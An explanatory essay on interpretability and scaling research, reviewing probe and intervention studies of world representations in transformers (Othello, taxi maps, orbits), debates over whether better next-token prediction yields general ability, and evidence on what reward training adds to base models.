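Researchers can test whether a network keeps track of what a text describes by recording the network's internal activity while it processes the text, since a prediction score can't show this. They usually train a probe to identify one fact from this activity, such as which drawer a coin is in. If the probe is right about texts it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about the coin's location.

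A successful probe is weaker evidence than it sounds. A powerful probe may itself work out the coin's location from traces of the wording, and a network may contain a fact without using it. Probes even get partial results from networks that have learned nothing. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) fitted a simple probe to an untrained network that read taxi routes. The probe predicted the positions of Manhattan's intersections with an R² of 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. After the network was trained, the R² was 0.99.

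An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers keep the text the same but change the activity that seems to represent the coin's location, from the pattern for "left drawer" to the pattern for "right drawer". If the predicted word changes from "left" to "right", and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the network was using that activity to choose the word.

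### Beakers and chests

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) is an early study of this kind. It used BART and T5, two models trained to restore damaged text, a task close to next-token prediction but not identical to it. The researchers trained both models further on two kinds of text. One lists the contents of some beakers and then gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. The other comes from computer-generated adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. From a line such as "You pick up the key", a reader has to infer that the chest is now empty.

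A linear probe can only add up weighted activity, so it can't do much reasoning of its own. It recovered the complete state of the adventure from T5 in 53.8% of cases, compared with 11.3% from an untrained network. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start was right in 9.7% of cases. The probe did worse on the beakers, with 14.3% for T5 and 0.4% for the untrained network. Most of T5's advantage on the adventures came from its original training on general text, since a network trained only on the adventures reached 14.4%.

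For the intervention, the team used two texts with the same starting contents, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. They copied the activity for the empty second beaker into the run where only the first had been emptied. No text had produced this combination, which should represent two empty beakers. After the change, T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, up from at most 38% before. The models therefore used their record of the beakers, though it was often wrong. They were small models by today's standards, and most people would find the tasks very easy.

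### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where players placed discs, such as "C4". To tell which moves are legal, one needs to know the current colour of every disc, which may have changed many times without being recorded.

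*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network trained to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, yet its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

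A probe with one hidden layer read the state of each square off the network with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the network's activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting every square that the network wrongly included or left out, they found an average of 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. On altered boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the right moves could not have come from any game in the training data.

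Linear probes had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%, so its record of the board seemed to have a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, whereas the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75% for black and white. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner in its record of the board, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose categories that the network doesn't use.

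Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello network also used shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it was using the board as well as the shortcuts.

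Othello is a favourable case because nearly every token depends on the board and random games are easy to generate. Another copy of the network, trained on about 110,000 games between human experts, chose illegal moves 5% of the time, and the probe's error rate on it never fell below 9%.

### Uncertainty about hidden states

The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board. Most texts leave the reader unsure about the situation they describe, so an ideal predictor has to represent the probabilities of different possible situations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities in small transformers trained on data from artificial sources.

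One source had three hidden states. The probabilities an ideal observer would assign to them after reading a text can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible texts form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled which text went with which point.

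Another source repeatedly produced two random digits and a third that depended on both. An ideal predictor of this source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer kept these states distinct even when the differences didn't yet affect its predictions. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The distinctions were spread over several layers and weren't contained in the last layer alone. The map fitted from internal states to beliefs is a kind of probe, so this result doesn't show that the network used the beliefs.

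Real text has no known list of hidden states to compare with a model's representations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. While a Google model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A new network with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the text. A linear probe on that network identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. Each token gave only about a tenth of a bit of evidence, so prediction training can pick up a faint hidden cause, though this one was much simpler than a plot.

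*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fed a large pretrained language model lists of numbers drawn from a random source, and found that the model's activity traced smooth curves as the source's average and spread changed. Changing the activity along these curves altered the intended estimate with fewer side effects than changing it in a straight line.

Stories usually contain several things to track at once. Three objects that can each be in ten places have 1,000 possible arrangements, but if the objects move independently, three separate lists of ten probabilities are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks use separate lists, each in its own part of the network's activity. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that these parts overlap in pretrained models.

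### What a character doesn't know

To predict where Ana will look, a model also has to separate her beliefs from the facts. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 3 70B does this in short stories where two characters each fill a container and may or may not see what the other does. The network labels characters, objects and contents by their order of appearance and stores the labels together. When asked what a character believes, it uses the labels to look back and retrieve the right word. In stories where one character can see the other, a further label lets the model also retrieve what the other character did. The team tested this by copying activity between runs on different stories and checking that the answers changed as expected.

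This mechanism resembles working out the answer when it is needed more than updating a running record. A perfect predictor that can reread its text could also work this way. The model had been through post-training and the stories followed a fixed pattern, so the finding is only weak evidence of how base models handle novels.

### A street map that seemed to be missing

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reported an apparently clear case of good prediction without a situation model. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained on random routes gave a legal next turn about 99% of the time. The team then had it generate many rides and drew the map these rides implied, using real streets wherever possible. The map still contained streets with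 impossible orientations and flyovers across other roads. Correct rides with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the map's faults.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the same network and reached a different conclusion. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 test cases, they then replaced the activity for the taxi's true position with the activity for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. The network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they inserted the activity for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the activity unchanged.

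The network made errors when it lost track of its position on the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger. The rides used to draw the map made this likely, because start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the right intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

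This explanation does not apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the position at only 13% of intersections, or 17% when the training routes included some noise. These networks did represent the rough direction of the destination, and in the original study they too almost always gave a legal next turn on ordinary rides. When the researchers forced detours, these networks completed at most 0.2% of rides, compared with 63% for the network with the map.

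These networks are the better evidence that a network can predict fairly well without a coherent map. But predicting a legal turn is easy, since several turns are often legal, and a network can predict one without giving every turn its true probability. The test therefore doesn't show that the networks' log loss was close to the minimum.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets, which it then predicted very accurately. They also gave it a little information about the forces on the planets and tested how it extrapolated. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in line with his law, but the forces this network predicted fitted a nonsensical law.

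In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how the original study turned positions into tokens. It had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits, using real numbers instead of tokens and adding some noise to the past positions.

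| Past positions the network could see | How well a probe recovered the force (R²) | How well a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given two positions of the planet, it represented the force, as Newton would. When it was given a hundred, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler would, and predicted better. This case doesn't fit well with Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the reality that produced the token, because the better predictor represented the force less accurately. But it still had a coherent model of the orbit, so the result is evidence against the need for one particular explanation, not against the need to represent the situation. The study probed the networks' representations without intervening on them, and Liu and colleagues only speculate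 that the Newtonian network would predict unfamiliar orbits better.

### Shortcuts in arithmetic and planning

Language models can do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how Llama 3 8B answers short sums and found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range. Several such rules together single out one answer, much as Claude 3.5's separate mechanisms do for 36 + 59. The combined rules explained most of the model's correct answers, and the team found no general procedure like the one children learn at school. A model can therefore get many sums right by a different method from the textbook one, although its rules do extract real facts about the numbers.

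A shortcut can stop a network from learning a planning task at all. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's 2024 paper on the pitfalls of next-token prediction uses a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre. The network receives a shuffled list of connections and a destination at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that destination. A person can solve this by tracing the arm back from the destination.

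During training, the network always sees the correct path so far. Each arm has only one way onward, so once the first step is given, the network can find every later step in the list of connections. It learns this rule quickly, and then only the first step can train it to look ahead. Tracing the arm halfway back from the destination doesn't improve its guess, so training can't reward partial progress, just as with the hash. With five arms, the network ends up choosing one at random and reaches the destination a fifth of the time.

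Such a network is not a good predictor, because its loss on the first step is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, where an ideal predictor's would be zero. The experiment therefore doesn't count against the second premise, but it does count against Hinton's claim that training forces a network to understand.

Transformers have done better on other planning tasks. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) trained transformers to tell which actions are possible after a sequence of earlier ones, in five standard planning problems. Explicit rules were then extracted from the trained networks, and ordinary planning software could use them to solve problems with new starting points and goals. But the training data included labelled examples of impossible actions, which ordinary text rarely provides, and transformers with the usual attention mechanism failed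 on long sequences.

### Changing what the network predicts

If next-token training puts too little pressure on a network to keep a compact record, a different training goal might add some. The network could predict several tokens ahead or, as in Teoh and colleagues' method, also predict its own next internal state. Teoh and colleagues compared these goals on the random taxi rides, training for six passes through the data.

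| Training goal | Legal next turn on ordinary rides | Valid rides between new pairs of places | Same continuation after two routes to the same place | Valid rides despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 65% | 85% |
| Several tokens | 100% | 98.1% | 64% | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 98.7% | 71% | 95% |

All three networks scored 100% on the next-turn test, so it could not reveal the differences shown in the other columns. On the star-shaped maps, predicting the next internal state raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

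*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a drawback of predicting several tokens. Its example has two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because both end at E, training on the token two steps ahead makes the network represent C and D more similarly. This also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. The researchers reduced such errors by tying the predictions to the network's actual later states.

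Training models to predict their own internal states has so far brought small gains on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Plain next-token training gave the best perplexity, 10.5 against 10.9 for the version that predicted its internal states two steps ahead. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict words that depend on the whole passage, the two-step version scored 43.9% and the plain model 42.1%, but the version that predicted one step ahead scored slightly lower than the plain model.

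### What is left of the second premise

The second premise is that a model cannot feasibly predict the right tokens without working out the situation. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes make this hard to maintain for ordinary test scores, since they nearly always named a legal turn but represented few intersections reliably. The premise has held up better for success on every variation. When forced detours made the next turn depend on where the taxi was, the networks without a map failed almost every time.

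None of these experiments found a network that gave the ideal probabilities in every context without tracking the situation, but they couldn't rule one out. Most of them used a game, a city or an artificial source, where researchers know the true state and many tokens depend on it. Fewer tokens depend on the state in ordinary text, so training is less likely to produce a complete record of it. A language model might keep track of Ana's coin through a short story but lose track of it in a long one, or keep track of it throughout and still use a shortcut to predict the word "left".

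## Whether general ability follows from better prediction

Many people expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. In 2023, Joar Skalse reconstructed their argument in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay that collects objections to it:

1. Next-word prediction is AI-complete, because it would let a machine answer questions as well as people do, and many researchers think that this takes general intelligence.
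2. Language models get steadily better at prediction as developers add parameters, text and training time, and the trend is heading for at least human performance.
3. So developers who keep making models larger will reach AGI.

Step 2 relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's log loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, say these laws led them to build ever larger systems.

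The argument fails as it stands. Skalse points out that GPT-3, and even GPT-1, already predicted text better than people but did not answer questions as well as people do. He considers two ways to repair the argument. In the "circuits" repair, a model that had become as good at prediction as it could get would contain internal circuits for most of the tasks that make up intelligent behaviour. In the "scores" repair, the model's predictions would be so close to ideal that anyone could get human-level answers from it by writing the right prompt.

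The circuits repair requires a strong form of the necessity claim, in which a good predictor must contain whatever a system needs for planning and doing research, as well as keep track of Ana's coin. It also requires someone to get these parts to do something other than continue text. The scores repair requires neither, because Mahoney's reduction turns good probabilities into good answers no matter how the machine computes the probabilities.

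But the version of the argument based on scores also applies to a program that merely stores its training text, since with unlimited text that program would predict ideally too. Skalse therefore adds the premise that language models must reach ideal prediction with a practical amount of text and computing power. He compares the trend to a ladder, which gets taller in proportion to the material used but will never reach the Moon.

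Skalse also asks why a system trained to write what one would expect to find on the internet should be able to do original research. A commenter replied that people on the internet reason and analyse experiments, so it is plausible that the simplest program for predicting their text does too. Skalse answered that training may not find the simplest program. He suggests imagining a random forest, an older kind of learning program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, trained on all of GPT-3's text. It would also keep improving with more data, but few people think a big enough one would be AGI. The example shows that steady improvement alone is little evidence of general ability, but not that language models work like random forests. The networks that learned Othello and the map of Manhattan suggest that language models can do better.

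### How much ability is in the last bits

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepts that "language modeling is AGI-complete". A model that knew every pattern in its text could write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of geometry, or play all the economists in a round-table discussion, because failing at either would increase its log loss. nostalgebraist also accepts that the loss will keep falling, possibly to the entropy of text.

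The argument that better prediction leads to general ability may be correct, but it is unclear how soon it will matter. It is urgent if ten times the computing power makes a model noticeably more intelligent, but has no practical use if that takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Most of the abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any test to measure.

In a 2021 post, nostalgebraist saw little sign that larger models had new abilities. They seemed to make the same mistakes as smaller ones, only less often. GPT-3 could still write a plot summary in which the headmaster in *Harry Potter* dies and later turns up alive in a hospital. In the same post, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it".

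Gwern Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 came out, he gives rough figures for what a network learns as its loss falls.

| What the network has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and some punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | under 3 |
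| Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

Once a network has learned everything easy, further gains in prediction are tiny. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't know whether to write "he" or "she" loses one bit on a sentence of 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Remembering whether someone is alive saves even less, because the question rarely comes up. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because at that stage a network can improve only by learning to reason about causes, motives and arguments.

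He calls this thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never used to convince him. Many algorithms would solve AI in theory if someone had a computer bigger than the universe, and next-word prediction could have been another. It might have required more text than exists, or networks might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's experimental results changed his mind, because the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt even though OpenAI had mainly made an old design larger.

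nostalgebraist disputes what the experiment showed. Nobody can learn French from a hundred translated sentences, so GPT-3 must have known French already, and the examples only told it that someone wanted a translation. BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did about as well on most of the same tests once researchers had trained it directly on each task. nostalgebraist concludes that prompting is a poor way to find out what a base model can do, because the model imitates whichever writer the text suggests, including that writer's mistakes. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, you put food at the end of it.

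### A forecast from indistinguishable text

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text well enough to match scientists at writing papers. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as good at writing them as the scientists are. Their estimate therefore depends on how much text the expert has to read before noticing a difference.

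An ideal judge knows both the true probabilities and the model's. Log loss determines how much text such a judge needs to tell the model's writing from human writing. On average, each token gives the judge about as many bits of evidence as the model's excess loss, which is its loss above the entropy. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. If the excess loss is 0.01 bits per token, the judge needs about 320 tokens. Human judges miss most of the evidence, and one who notices a tenth of it needs about 3,200 tokens.

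A scaling law then connects the excess loss to computing power:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the entropy. Researchers estimate *E* and the other constants by training many models. Reducing the excess loss to a tenth takes about three million times as much computing power, given the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and the best division of computing power between model size and training text. It takes the same increase for the model's text to pass as human-written over ten times the length.

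Barnett and Besiroglu had to estimate the remaining numbers by averaging guesses from colleagues at Epoch, their research group. They put human judges at roughly 10 to 290 times slower than the ideal judge, and the length of text needed for AI that would transform the economy at roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. The resulting forecast was so broad that it gave a noticeable probability to amounts of computing power that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct it to reflect that no such AI had appeared. They describe the forecast as a soft upper bound, since a system can be competent without being a good mimic, as when a program wins at Go with moves that no person would play.

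This method requires no assumption about understanding, but like any average, it can hide rare failures. A predictor that fails only on a kind of hard question that comes up once in a million tokens would typically fool a judge of ordinary text for about a million tokens. That is far beyond the top of the range, so the predictor would count as human-level. A judge who could ask questions might discover the failure with the first question.

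### Log loss and test scores

Several groups have measured whether models with a lower loss do better at other tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured each model's log loss on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. Models with a lower average loss tended to have higher average scores. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and a line fitted to the results typically missed a model's average score by about three points. The models came from different companies and differed in design and training text.

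The link was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, such as when the researchers compared loss on web pages with scores in mathematics. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models' training data probably included some of the test questions. They also chose only well-trained models, so the line may not fit models that are just beginning to acquire an ability.

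Average loss predicts scores this well because, in the models that companies have built, more computing power and more text improve easy and hard predictions together. A network with no grasp of the situation could fail on the few tokens that depend on it and still have a low average loss, but training may never produce one. The correlation therefore describes how these networks learn, and a different kind of predictor with the same loss might not have the same abilities.

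For programming, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* that the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, rose in a straight line as the loss fell. Each tenth of a bit saved therefore multiplied the score by the same factor, which fits Branwen's idea that later bits are worth more. Before testing the models, the researchers trained them briefly on about 5,000 examples in the right format. On one benchmark, this cut the number of blank answers given by StarCoder2-3B, a small model, from 136 to 1. As nostalgebraist had argued, a base model's raw answers can hide what it can do.

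Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict than average performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse. The choice of text used to measure the loss could also change which training text looked best.

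Differences in training text explain some of this disorder. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models trained on the same text have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on a single curve. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes very deep networks in which a lower training loss did not bring better scores, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that some models with a lower loss did worse after further training.

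### What models can do in late 2026

In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen explained that models learn to reason late because memorising facts reduces the loss a lot, whereas getting a reasoning question right helps predict the next token only "once in a great while". He guessed that AI might next improve suddenly at mathematics.

That guess has held up much better than the forecast that models' abstract reasoning would amount to little. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's best school students. As of late 2026, AI systems have also solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

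Mahoney's reduction doesn't show that an ideal predictor could solve an open problem. An ideal predictor gives the probabilities of what people write. Many people have written "Proof that P ≠ NP" at the top of a page, claiming to show that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Every such proof so far has been wrong or incomplete, so an ideal predictor of their text would probably continue with another failed proof. A model that came closer to ideal prediction would get better at predicting these failures. The scores repair therefore can't explain the new theorems.

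To predict thousands of correct proofs, a network may have to develop ways of reasoning that its developers can later direct at new problems. But the systems that solve open problems were also trained with rewards. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned by attempting millions of problems, and its training rewarded proofs that a checking program accepted. How far the new theorems support the claim that general ability follows from better prediction depends on how much of the ability the base model had before this further training.

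### What training with rewards adds

In the kind of reward training that has most improved models' mathematics and programming, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer against the known solution or runs the code. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem. For example, if a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and the reward-trained version on 60%, the reward-trained version is far better when each gets one attempt. But with 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so in a sense it could already solve the problem before the reward training.

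The reward-trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one collection of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more at 128 attempts. Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on a set of school problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. They conclude that training with rewards makes a model use its good reasoning more often but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can.

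*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school problems that a small model solved only after reward training, although the base model had solved each of them when given up to 64 attempts. But much longer training raised another model's accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper interprets as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the improvement more precisely. They ran a base model from the Qwen family alongside its reward-trained version on 120 problems from an American mathematics competition and compared the two models' most likely next token at each position. These differed at only about 4% of positions. The researchers also tried several ways of changing what the base model wrote.

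| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| By the base model alone | 10.0% |
| By the base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| With the reward-trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| By the reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually does, recovered a third of the improvement from reward training. Taking 4% of the tokens from the reward-trained model, and letting the base model write the rest, recovered nine tenths. The base model evidently had most of the necessary skill. But it would not have chosen those crucial tokens itself, and making it favour its own most likely answers did not help on these problems.

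Other experiments found that reward training can add to what a model is able to do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes one by Yuan and colleagues in which a model had learned two operations separately but had never seen them combined. Reward training taught it to apply one to the result of the other, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that look things up with tools over several steps. The reward-trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics.

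The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed on about 60% of attempts. Someone could say the base model already had the ability, since its chance was never zero, or that training created it, since nobody would have waited for 70,000 attempts. The models that Yue, Zhang and their colleagues compared had at most 32 billion parameters and worked on problems with known answers. Their results don't show whether, when a trained model proves a new theorem, its base model would ever have written the proof.

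The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no method in a broad family of reward training can improve a base model that never produces a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) got around this by giving a model a little help from a teacher on problems it always failed. Once the model sometimes succeeded, reward training could take over, and the model solved a wider range of problems than with rewards alone.

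Qu argues that the outcome therefore depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, rewards make them common. If it can do every step but rarely combines them, rewards may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the steps, it first needs more training on suitable text. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could do every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, rewards led to large gains.
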